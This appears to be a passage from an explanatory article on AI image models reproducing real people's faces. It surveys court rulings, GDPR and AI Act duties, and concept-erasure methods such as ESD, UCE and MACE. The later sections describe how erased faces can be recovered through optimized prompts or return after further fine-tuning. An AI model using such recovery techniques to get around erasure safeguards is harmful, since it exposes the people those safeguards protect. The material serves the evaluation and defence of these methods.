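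In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency sued the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported. Getty still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, but ruled that it must contain a copy of the work at some point. She compared the model with a memory chip from an earlier case, which was an infringing copy only while it briefly held a copy of the work. In her view, Stable Diffusion's parameters had never held one and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" they had learned.

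A week later, on November 11, the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in OpenAI's models, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It left open exactly how memorization works. Hogan Lovells explains that it did not matter to the court that the models store the lyrics as probability values. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

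The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts considered different facts. In London, both sides agreed that the model's parameters did not store the visual information in Getty's photos, so the judge never had to decide whether Stable Diffusion had memorized any of them. In Munich, simple prompts had returned the lyrics. A claimant whose photo a model reproduced almost unchanged, as happened with Ann Graham Lotz's, could dispute the point Getty conceded.

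The London judge also found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had infringed a Getty trademark by generating a blurred version of its watermark, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. Like a template, the watermark recurs across many different photos.

Neither ruling is settled. Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that OpenAI's appeal in Germany was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. The Suno judgment isn't final either.

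The EU's Court of Justice may soon say more about who is responsible for AI output. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that a court adviser, whose opinion isn't binding, suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright.

### What a person can demand under the GDPR

The woman in the raincoat can ask a developer whether it holds data about her and request a copy. The developer could search its training captions for her name, but catalog captions rarely name the person pictured. A face search would work better, but the developer would have to process her biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data.

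She can also object. Developers who collect photos from the web usually can't ask everyone for consent, so they tend to rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. Under the three conditions the EDPB describes, the developer must have a lawful, specific and real interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the person's interests must not outweigh it.

A developer that kept thousands of copies of one catalog photo may struggle to meet the second condition, because removing most of them would have done little harm to the model's performance. The third condition depends partly on what the woman in the photo could reasonably expect. If she posed for a rainwear shop, she expected shoppers to see the photo, but probably not that an image generator would put her face on other people's products.

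If she objects for reasons relating to her own situation, the company has to stop using her data unless it needs the data for a legal claim or can show compelling grounds that override her interests. She can demand erasure if her objection succeeds or if the company processed her data unlawfully.

Deleting her photo from the training collection doesn't change a model already trained on it. According to the EDPB, regulators can fine a company, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. Any order must be proportionate, so regulators should consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the cost and feasibility of a remedy, and whether retraining would be enough.

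One woman's complaint is therefore unlikely to lead to the deletion of a large model. The EDPB mentions less drastic measures, including output filters and techniques that try to remove a person from a trained model. It also suggests letting people report memorization along with the prompt that produced it, so the developer can reproduce the problem. This would work well for leaks, because the woman could send the catalog photo and the prompt "woman in a yellow raincoat".

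A filter that blocks her face would create its own privacy problem, because the service would have to store a face embedding of her. It also wouldn't work on copies of the model that other people had already downloaded. The Munich court faced a similar difficulty with song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still required the provider to prevent further infringements.

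Under the European Data Protection Board's approach, an image service that runs another company's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, for example by looking for a ruling from a court or regulator. A shop that sells a poster of a real person also needs a legal basis for using that person's picture, though the GDPR doesn't cover someone who makes a poster purely for personal use.

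Unlike California's section 3344, these rights don't depend on a knowing use. A regulator can order a company to stop even if the company never intended to reproduce anyone. But the Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that fines require intent or negligence. A developer that ignored a detailed complaint would find it hard to deny negligence.

### Regulators have dealt mainly with other problems

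No regulator appears to have decided a case about a likeness that nobody requested. One of the closest complaints concerns text. In April 2024, the privacy group NOYB complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT had given incorrect information about a person, and that OpenAI had neither corrected it nor explained what data it held, according to *Generative AI and data protection*. If an image service generated a false scene with a real person's face, it could likewise be asked to correct the image and explain what data it held.

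In October 2025, Italy's data protection regulator ordered Clothoff, a service that makes fake nude pictures from photos, to stop processing Italian users' data. Clothoff's users supplied the photos and wanted those people in the result, so the order doesn't settle what a developer must do when its model produces a real person's face that nobody asked for.

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that whether information counts as personal data should depend on whether the organization holding it can identify the person with the means available to it. A service could then argue that it can't identify the stranger in the T-shirt, even if her friends would recognize her. The same proposal would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Neither change takes effect unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member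 states, adopt it.

### Does an accidental likeness need a label?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition doesn't mention intent, so a photorealistic picture of a real singer can be a deep fake even if the user typed only "a famous pop-star". An obvious cartoon of her wouldn't be one, because it wouldn't appear authentic.

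The definition, read literally, could also cover a chance resemblance. It refers to content that "resembles" existing people and doesn't require that the model learned from them. Almost any realistic face resembles somebody, so this reading would make nearly every generated portrait a deep fake. A narrower reading would require people to recognize a particular person, but the text doesn't include that requirement.

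The act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect, whether or not it shows a real person. Anyone who uses a system professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial, though a less intrusive disclosure is enough for evidently artistic or satirical works.

The provider's duty is easier to apply to an accidental likeness, because the company doesn't have to recognize anyone. A shop that believes the woman on its poster is invented has no obvious reason to add a visible label. The law doesn't list ignorance as an exception, but authorities must consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

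The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for both duties. The Commission's November 2025 package included extra time for the machine-readable marks on systems already on the market, so the date for those systems may differ. A label would tell buyers the poster is synthetic, but the woman couldn't use this rule to have it withdrawn.

### Likeness laws in Denmark and China

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a more direct remedy, a change to copyright law that would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent. The protection would cover private people as well as performers and last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody.

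The draft concerns publication, so generating a picture and deleting it wouldn't be a violation. It doesn't require the publisher to have meant to depict the person, though a defendant could argue that "imitation" implies that someone set out to copy an original. The government planned for the change to take effect on March 31, 2026. Anyone relying on it would need to check whether parliament has adopted it, and in what form.

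China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, protects portrait rights. Article 1018 defines a likeness as the external image of a specific person, in a medium such as a video, sculpture or painting, by which others can identify them. A likeness can therefore include more than the face. Article 1019 generally forbids making, using or publishing someone's likeness without consent, and it specifically forbids falsifying one with information technology. Unlike China's older law, the code does not require a profit motive.

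The ban on making a likeness goes further than the Danish draft because it could apply before anyone publishes the picture. But the code exempts some uses, including necessary news reporting and personal study using likenesses already public. The words "specific person" also suggest that a chance resemblance isn't enough, much as California's common law might require some connection to the claimant.

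Under the code's general rules, intent matters mainly for compensation, which normally requires proof of fault. A person can demand that an infringement stop without proving fault. The Beijing Internet Court applied this distinction in 2024 after a voice actor found a synthetic version of her voice in an app. The code extends the portrait rules to voices, and the court ruled that the synthetic voice was recognizably hers. It ordered two companies that had used her recordings to develop the voice to pay 250,000 yuan. The app's operator owed no damages because it wasn't at fault.

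A shop that unknowingly printed the woman's face would be in a similar position to that operator, at least until she complained. The developer's position is less certain, because the two companies in Beijing chose to turn one person's recordings into a voice product, whereas an image developer may not know which of the millions of faces in its training data the model can reproduce.

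## How does concept erasure remove a person from a model?

To stop a model from drawing the woman in the yellow raincoat, its developer could delete her photos from the training data and train the model again. Developers rarely do this because it costs too much. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 hours of graphics processor time. The filtering only partly worked. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the new model's pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4. The developer would also have to find all the woman's photos, and repeat the process when the next person complained.

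Concept erasure changes a trained model so that, ideally, it no longer draws the chosen person but otherwise works exactly as before. It alters the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so unlike an output classifier, the change stays in place when someone downloads the files. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) cites FLUX.2 as a recent image model whose release already reflects this research.

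Most methods start from a person's name because researchers developed them to block prompts that name someone. An unrequested face appears in response to other words, so how well a method prevents identity leakage depends heavily on which part of the model it changes.

### Steering away from a name

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs a name but no photos. The software makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. In each step, the copy in training generates a half-finished picture from the name. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without any text. The software combines the two estimates into a target:

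target = ε(x) − η × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the half-finished picture, c is the name, ε(x) is the frozen copy's estimate without text, and ε(x, c) is its estimate with the name. The term in brackets is the difference the name makes, and η sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. The software then adjusts the other copy so its estimate with the name comes closer to the target. ESD repeats this 1,000 times.

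ESD applies guidance in reverse. In the earlier guidance example, the value was 0.5 with the text and 0.3 without it, a difference of 0.2. With η = 1, ESD subtracts that difference from 0.3, so the training target is 0.1. After training, using the person's name in a prompt moves the picture away from their face.

The formula follows from a simple aim. For a prompt with the name, the new model should generate each picture with a probability proportional to

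P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where P(x) is how likely the original model is to generate the picture without a prompt, and P(c | x) is how strongly it links the picture to the name. Suppose two pictures are equally common, and the model links one to the name with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.01. With η = 1, the second becomes 90 times as likely as the first. Gandikota and colleagues rewrote P(c | x) with Bayes' rule and took the gradient of the logarithm, which tells a diffusion model in which direction to change a picture. Noise estimates can stand in for these gradients, and this gives the target above.

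ESD has two versions that change different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. ESD-u changes the rest of the network, which contributes visual features whether or not the prompt mentions them. It also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles.

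ESD-u looks like the better choice for a singer who appears when users type "a famous pop-star", because her name isn't in the prompt. But her face shares most of its features with other people's, so a global change could easily damage other faces too. Gandikota and colleagues tested artists, nudity and objects, but not people. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tested both versions on celebrities in *MACE*. ESD removed the celebrities, but fewer of the resulting pictures contained a face. This isn't surprising, since the formula specifies what to move away from but not what to move toward.

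### Steering toward a substitute

Concept ablation, which Kumari and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a destination. As *All but One* (2023) explains, it maps the unwanted concept to a broader "anchor" concept. For a singer, the anchor could be "a person", and the training target for her name becomes

target = ε(x, anchor)

so that her name gives whatever the anchor gives. The developer has to choose the anchor with care. If the singer's name leads to "a famous pop-star", and that prompt already produces her, the edit achieves nothing.

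*All but One* warns that erasing one concept can also affect nearby ones. Lu and colleagues found that concept ablation had little effect when applied to 100 public figures at once. But in *Anonymization Prompt Learning for Facial Privacy-Preserving Text-to-Image Generation*, Shi, Zhang and Shan (2024) applied it to 100 public figures and found that every name then produced a random person. When they prompted the model with 100 other names, the average similarity between the generated faces and the real people was 0.012, down from 0.303 before the ablation.

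The length of training may explain the disagreement. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) note in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that the method's creators suggest 100 training steps per concept, which would mean 10,000 steps for 100 people. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested the method, the model deteriorated after 1,000 steps.

### Calculating new weights directly

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, doesn't train the model at all. It uses the fact that cross-attention multiplies each text vector by two matrices. One product, the key, determines which parts of the picture a word affects. The other, the value, determines what the word contributes there. UCE replaces both matrices with new ones that minimize

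Σ |W·cᵢ − W₀·cᵢ*|² + Σ |W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ|²

where W₀ is the old matrix and W is the new one. The first sum covers the text vectors that the developer wants to edit. Each cᵢ, such as a singer's name, should now give the output that a substitute cᵢ*, such as "a person", gave before. The second sum covers vectors to preserve, such as other singers' names, whose output should stay the same.

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

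W = (Σ W₀·cᵢ*·cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀·cⱼ·cⱼᵀ) × (Σ cᵢ·cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ·cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The small T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product in the second bracket is a square matrix. The inverse of that bracket corrects for the overlap between text vectors. Gandikota and colleagues report that the whole edit takes less than a minute.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors point in enough different directions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes UCE with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists and helps preserve other concepts. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs UCE with this kind of regularization, weighted at λ = 0.5.

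### A name, a description and the same face

A small example shows what such an edit does to a prompt without the name. Suppose that three perpendicular text vectors of length 1 represent "Michael Jackson", "a person", and "the king of pop, known for the moonwalk". Before the edit, the name and the description both give the output F, Jackson's face, and "a person" gives G, a generic face.

The developer edits only the name and keeps the new weights near the old ones by minimizing

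|W·name − G|² + λ × |W − W₀|²

This is the form used in TIME, the earlier method that UCE generalizes. The solution is

W = (G·nameᵀ + λ·W₀) × (name·nameᵀ + λ·I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. For the name, the new weights give

(G + λ·F) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, the output is two-thirds generic and one-third Jackson. With λ = 0.1, it is about 91% generic. These proportions apply to the numbers the image network receives, so the picture won't necessarily look like an average of two faces.

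For the description, the new weights give λ·F / λ = F, the same output as before the edit. A user who types "the king of pop, known for the moonwalk" therefore still gets images of Jackson.

The reason is that the weights change by

(G − F)·nameᵀ / (1 + λ)

and this affects another text vector only to the extent that it points the same way as the name. Real text vectors do overlap, so real edits carry over in part. If the description has a similarity of 0.6 to the name and λ is 0.5, it gives 0.6·F + 0.4·G, which is still mostly Jackson. If another singer's name has a similarity of 0.3 to Jackson's, her output shifts as well, by 0.2 × (G − F). The overlap that helps to catch descriptions therefore also harms other people, which is why UCE has a list of vectors to preserve.

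The developer can add the description to the edits, but there are many ways to describe Jackson. An edit to his name would probably have even less effect on the prompt "a famous singer", which has less in common with his name. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticizes ESD for targeting one concept without considering related ones.

UCE can also make only a limited number of edits. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists before the pictures got much worse. At 500 artists, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from about 31 to 21. People seem to be harder to erase than artists. Lu and colleagues found that once UCE had erased more than ten celebrities, recognition of the ones they wanted to keep dropped rapidly.

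### A hundred people at once

Lu and colleagues designed MACE to address the way a text encoder spreads information about a name to the other words in the prompt. In one test, they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-text marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. This fits Kim and No's finding that the end marker summarizes the whole prompt.

MACE first removes these traces from the surrounding words. In "Bill Clinton walking", for example, a least-squares edit like UCE's makes "walking" behave as it would in "a person walking".

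It then trains a small add-on matrix for each name. The original model generates eight pictures of the person, other software marks where the person is, and the training weakens the attention between the name and that area. This training concentrates on low noise levels, where the picture is already fairly clear. At high noise levels, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is still a vague outline that could become Paul Wesley or anyone else, so a change there could also damage the model's images of other people named Paul.

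Finally, another least-squares calculation combines the add-ons into one set of weights. Simply averaging them would make them interfere with one another.

For the main test, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognizably. They erased 100 and tried to keep the other 100. A celebrity detector from the company GIPHY then tried to name the person in each picture:

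| Version | Erased people recognized | Retained people recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Edit of the surrounding words only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With add-ons, simple weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With add-ons, least-squares combination | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full method, with training at low noise levels | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The weighted sum removed the 100 people almost completely, but it also made most of the people it was meant to keep unrecognizable. The full method was a much better compromise, although about one picture in 23 still showed an erased person and recognition of the retained group fell by nine percentage points. Results got worse as the list grew from 10 people to 100, and Lu and colleagues expect that erasing thousands could be a problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions a later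 method, EMCID, that can make more than 1,000 edits at once, though other kinds of edits may be easier than removing faces.

The test used names, but *RealEra* (2024) also tried indirect references to celebrities, such as honorary titles and character names. Of the methods compared, MACE was best at preserving other people but slightly less effective against these references, as one would expect if edits to a name carry over only partly to other ways of referring to the person.

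### Adding a prefix to every prompt

Shi and colleagues' method, Anonymization Prompt Learning, puts a prefix of ten vectors in front of every prompt. The vectors don't correspond to real words, and training adjusts only them, not the model's weights.

They began with the names of 100 public figures and had ChatGPT describe each one. For Albert Einstein, the description was a male German-born physicist with a bushy mustache, unkempt hair and deep-set eyes. These descriptions alone almost never produced the actual person. The training target for a prompt with the name was

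target = ε(x, d) + α × [ε(x, d) − ε(x, n)]

where n is the name and d is the description. The first part steers toward a substitute, as concept ablation does, and the second pushes away from the person, as ESD does. A user who asks for Einstein should get a different physicist with a bushy mustache.

Shi and colleagues measured identity accuracy, the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the real person's, according to ArcFace. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prefix lowered it from 0.316 to 0.039 for the 100 people used in training and from 0.303 to 0.040 for 100 others. The prefix had evidently learned to respond to famous names in general. After a conversion, it also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, where identity accuracy for people not used in training fell from 0.272 to 0.079.

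The method was less successful with people added to the model later. Shi and colleagues taught it 50 new faces with DreamBooth, which trains a model further on a few photos of one person. The prefix reduced the similarity score for these faces only from 0.53 to 0.43. Shi and colleagues count this as effective anonymization, although 0.43 is well above the 0.30 that the original model reached for celebrities, a result they describe as highly accurate.

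The prefix was also trained to leave the model's estimates unchanged for ordinary captions. This keeps a prompt for an apple from producing a person, but the prefix should also preserve whatever the model draws for "Unisex T-Shirt", including the stranger's face. A company could therefore use this method against requests that name a person, but it is poorly suited to generic ones. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also leave the prefix out.

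### Flux-type models

ESD, concept ablation and UCE were built for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains why they don't transfer directly to Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. These newer models lack the separate cross-attention layers that many methods edit, and they use a second text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP.

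They also make a different kind of prediction. In place of the noise, the network estimates a velocity, the direction in which the half-finished picture should change. ESD's formula still works if velocities replace the noise estimates:

target = v(x) − η × [v(x, c) − v(x)]

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of concept erasure that adds a penalty on the attention the network gives to the person's name. It also describes DVE, which needs no training and treats a concept as a direction within the model's velocities.

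The best figures for removing faces from Flux come from *GEM* (2026), a method that combines an ESD-style frozen model with training over the whole path from noise to picture. The tests covered the removal of Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel, using 100 generated pictures, and whether the model could still draw Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. The original model scored 100 on both measures. In the main comparison, GEM left 2 detections of the erased person and an average of 90 for the other three. That average was 82.67 with ESD and 30.67 with EraseFlow, which removed the erased person completely.

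These are good results for a current type of model, but the test is much smaller than MACE's. Mandela, Clinton and Obama are also among the most photographed people in the world, and a model might more easily lose faces that are less familiar.

Another option is to edit the text encoder and leave the image network alone. *Localized Concept Erasure* does this with CLIP and then uses the edited encoder in Flux without further training. This cut the number of nude pictures by nearly half. Flux's T5 encoder, which was not edited, may account for some of the rest. The result concerns nudity, so it is weak evidence about erasing faces.

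*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) introduces CARE, a method that tries to separate what is specific to one celebrity from what all faces have in common. When CARE erased Bruce Lee, the score for how well the pictures matched his name was 18.42, compared with 20.67 for an earlier method, AdaVD. CARE also kept pictures of other celebrities closer to the original model's. For Tom Cruise, a measure of the difference was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. But neither measure compares faces, so a lower score for Bruce Lee could mean that a picture shows a different man or that it shows Lee in an unusual setting.

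### Models that build a picture in sequence

Autoregressive image models work more like language models. They divide a picture into small pieces, called tokens, and predict them one after another. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that MACE can't be used on these models because it relies on the noise levels of a diffusion model.

*EAR* (2025) adapted ESD to Janus-Pro, a model that handles both text and images, and *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) developed an erasure method for models that generate a coarse picture first and then refine it.

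Shakibania and colleagues explain why applying ESD directly to an autoregressive model goes wrong. ESD compares a prediction made with the person's name to one made without it. A diffusion model makes both predictions from the same half-finished picture. In an autoregressive model, each prediction depends on the tokens so far, and if the two predictions come from separate pictures, the pictures soon have little in common. One might show a man at a desk and the other a beach. The difference between the predictions then reflects much more than the name, and training on it damages the model before the concept disappears.

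The erasure method Obliviate has the original model generate a picture of the unwanted concept, then predict the next token at every position in that picture, with and without the text. To set the training target, it subtracts the difference that the text makes. Training uses all positions at once and matches the whole set of probabilities for the next token, because many different tokens can continue a picture equally well.

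On a difficult test for the model Liquid, Obliviate reduced the nudity score from 91.58 to 3.15. It also cut the detection of brand symbols to nearly zero on three models. Shakibania and colleagues tested it on explicit content, violence and brands, but not on people. Logos are at least like faces in that the model must have learned a specific appearance. But a logo has fewer close lookalikes than a face, so success with logos doesn't mean that Obliviate could erase one person's face and leave others intact.

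### Starting from a photo

A catalog model's name may never have appeared in the training captions, in which case the developer can't use it to remove her. Some newer methods start from her photo instead.

*Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced GUIDE, a method for generators that make only faces and take no text. Such a generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a face. Another network can find the code for a photo of a person, even if that person wasn't in the training data. GUIDE then changes the generator so that this code produces someone else's face.

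The average face might seem a natural replacement, but it would be a poor one for a person who already looks average. Seo and colleagues therefore go past the average to the other side:

new code = average − d × (person − average) / |person − average|

With d = 30, the usual setting, the model replaces a person whose code lies 12 units from the average with the face 30 units from the average in the opposite direction. Training also covers nearby codes, which are likely to produce the same person in another pose, and penalizes changes to other faces.

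For celebrities who weren't in the generator's training data, the similarity between the face before and after the edit was 0.03 for the photo GUIDE used and 0.17 for other photos of the same person. A simpler method that used the average face scored 0.28 on those other photos. One photo was enough for GUIDE to remove much of the likeness in the others. The edit took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

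GUIDE handles one person at a time. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to as many as 200 people. It learns a separate substitute face for each person and limits changes to the weights that matter most for similar faces. Using separate substitutes also makes it harder to tell who asked for removal, because someone with access to the generator could identify those people if they all turned into nearly the same face.

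After removing 50 people, GUIDE had also destroyed the faces it was supposed to keep. On one dataset, their similarity to their earlier versions was only 0.01, compared with 0.36 for SUGAR. But the people SUGAR had removed still had a similarity of 0.24, so the gap between retained and removed faces was fairly small. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked 60 people to match photos with generated faces after removing 20 identities. For retained people, participants found the right face 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. For removed people, 80% to 100% of participants failed to find the right face with either method. *LEGATO* (2026) also removes people from this kind of generator, and it includes tests on photos that the method hasn't used.

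Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, brought photo-based removal to a diffusion model. Arc2Face, which builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, takes a face embedding where the prompt would normally have a name, and it draws that person. The training target has the same form as Shi and colleagues', with embeddings in place of words:

target = ε(x, anchor) − η × [ε(x, person) − ε(x, anchor)]

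The anchor is another face. The edit changes little if that face is too similar to the person's, and picture quality drops if it is very different. The best compromise was a face with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the person's. A second training term keeps the model's predictions for other people unchanged.

Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues removed 50 people, one at a time and always from the original model. They measured how similar the generated faces were to the average embedding of each person's photos:

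| Method | Removed person | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

SISS is a method for removing specific training images, and WID is an earlier method for removing people from models like Arc2Face. PIU removed the person about as well as WID and did far less damage to the model's images of other people. Steering toward the anchor, a substitute for the person, wasn't enough on its own. In a smaller test with ten people, it left a similarity of 0.56 without a push away from the person (η = 0), and adding the push reduced that to 0.30.

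A score of 0.31 counts as a successful removal here, while Shi and colleagues treat about 0.30 as a highly accurate likeness. The two studies use different reference faces and generators, so their scores aren't comparable. The drop within each study is more informative than the final score.

*IREU* (2026) applies photo-based removal to services that make new portraits from a user's photo. It edits only the network that processes the photo. It finds the features that carry identity by comparing pairs of pictures that differ only in the face, then disturbs those features for the people being removed.

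PIU and IREU block requests that include the person's face, and GUIDE and SUGAR work on generators without prompts. Someone who types "woman in a yellow raincoat" supplies a prompt but no face, so none of these edits would block the request. The developer could use the catalog photo to confirm the leak, then use concept ablation to redirect the phrase toward an anchor that produces many different women in raincoats. This wouldn't require the woman's name, but other phrases could still lead to the same photo.

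## How completely does erasure remove a person?

Developers usually check an erasure by asking the model for the person by name, and most methods do well on that test. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on ten celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each celebrity, and GIPHY's celebrity detector checked the pictures. The original model drew the right person 62.8% of the time. After erasure, the rate was 8.5% with ESD, 2.2% with concept ablation and 0.1% with UCE. Artistic styles were much harder to remove, and the model still drew the right style 36.3% of the time after UCE, down from 63.8%.

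Translating the prompts into five other European languages made little difference for most methods, but the rate rose to 12.8% with concept ablation. Most names stay the same in Spanish or German, so the translated words around them probably weakened the edit.

A low recognition rate can be misleading, because a picture without a face also counts as a successful erasure. *TEA* (2026) therefore also reports how often a face appears. With up to ten celebrities erased, UCE still produced a face in more than 98% of pictures, so its low scores reflect a change of identity. ESD tends to remove the face altogether, so its low scores may not reflect such a change.

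The replacement face can also be a problem. If a method redirects a singer's name to "a celebrity", and the model generates another star for that phrase, the user gets a real person nobody requested. A test that checks only for the erased singer would count this as a success.

### Has the model forgotten the face?

*Forget-Me-Not* (2023), an early erasure method, defined forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content. A model that has forgotten a singer by this definition may still be able to draw her.

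Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish this kind of avoidance from destruction, in which the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept whatever the input. They compared seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, but no people. Researchers have recovered erased concepts by deliberate effort, and how often they succeed is one way to tell avoidance from destruction. These are the detection rates for five of the methods, with one of two kinds of search:

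| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after a deliberate search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

STEREO looks for prompts that still produce the erased concept and erases those too. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept. Both resisted the search far better than UCE, but they also did more damage to unrelated concepts. That search recovered the concept in 0.6% of pictures with gradient ascent, but the other search recovered it in 6.5%, so even gradient ascent's low rate depends on the search used.

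Other tests start from pictures instead of words. *TINA+* (2026) examined twelve methods and concluded that they often cut the link between text and image without removing the visual knowledge. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that edited models could still reconstruct pictures of supposedly erased concepts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues restored erased objects, styles, copyrighted content and nudity by feeding the edited model signals taken from the original one. They claim only that the edited model still responds to such signals. Some of the missing knowledge may have come from the signals themselves.

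That caution matters even more for faces, because a good face generator can reconstruct a photo of someone who was never in its training data. GUIDE's tests on unfamiliar celebrities required this ability. Reconstructing an erased singer's photo therefore doesn't prove that the model retains her likeness, unless it reconstructs her photo more easily than photos of comparable people it wasn't trained on.

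The evidence on people is more encouraging, though there is less of it. Moon and colleagues also tried prompts optimized to bring back the ten celebrities. With every erasure method, the person appeared in less than 5% of the pictures, compared with 43.7% for the original model. This was only one kind of attack, so a different one might bring the person back more often.

Knowledge of a person that only an expert can extract after erasure may still affect a user who types an innocent prompt, because a different phrase or later training could make it accessible again. It also matters legally in Europe, where the data protection board's test for anonymity considers what someone with direct access to the model could extract.

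### Faces that return after ordinary training

Companies often train a finished model further to add a product line or improve its portraits. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that this can undo an erasure even when nobody intends it. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the edited model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. The detector recognized the erased people at these rates:

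| Method | After erasure | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |

EraseDiff, SHS, SalUn and SDD all retrain some or all of the weights, as ESD does. SalUn and SDD hadn't removed the celebrities very well to begin with, but EraseDiff had removed all of them, and most came back.

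UCE barely changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect this is because its edit acts directly on the name, whereas MACE relies partly on training. Ranking methods on one test can mislead, since UCE was the hardest to undo by accident but among the easiest to defeat in the deliberate search, at least for objects and styles.

A small amount of further training can restore some of an erased person's likeness. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to do this. With ESD, the problem grew sharply as more people were erased, but the other six methods showed no such pattern.

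To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a much simpler, linear diffusion model. Erasure clears certain directions in the weights, and training on new photos pushes the weights in directions of its own. If the two overlap at all, the cleared directions change by at least

2 × √(1 − a) × √γ / (a × v + 1 − a)

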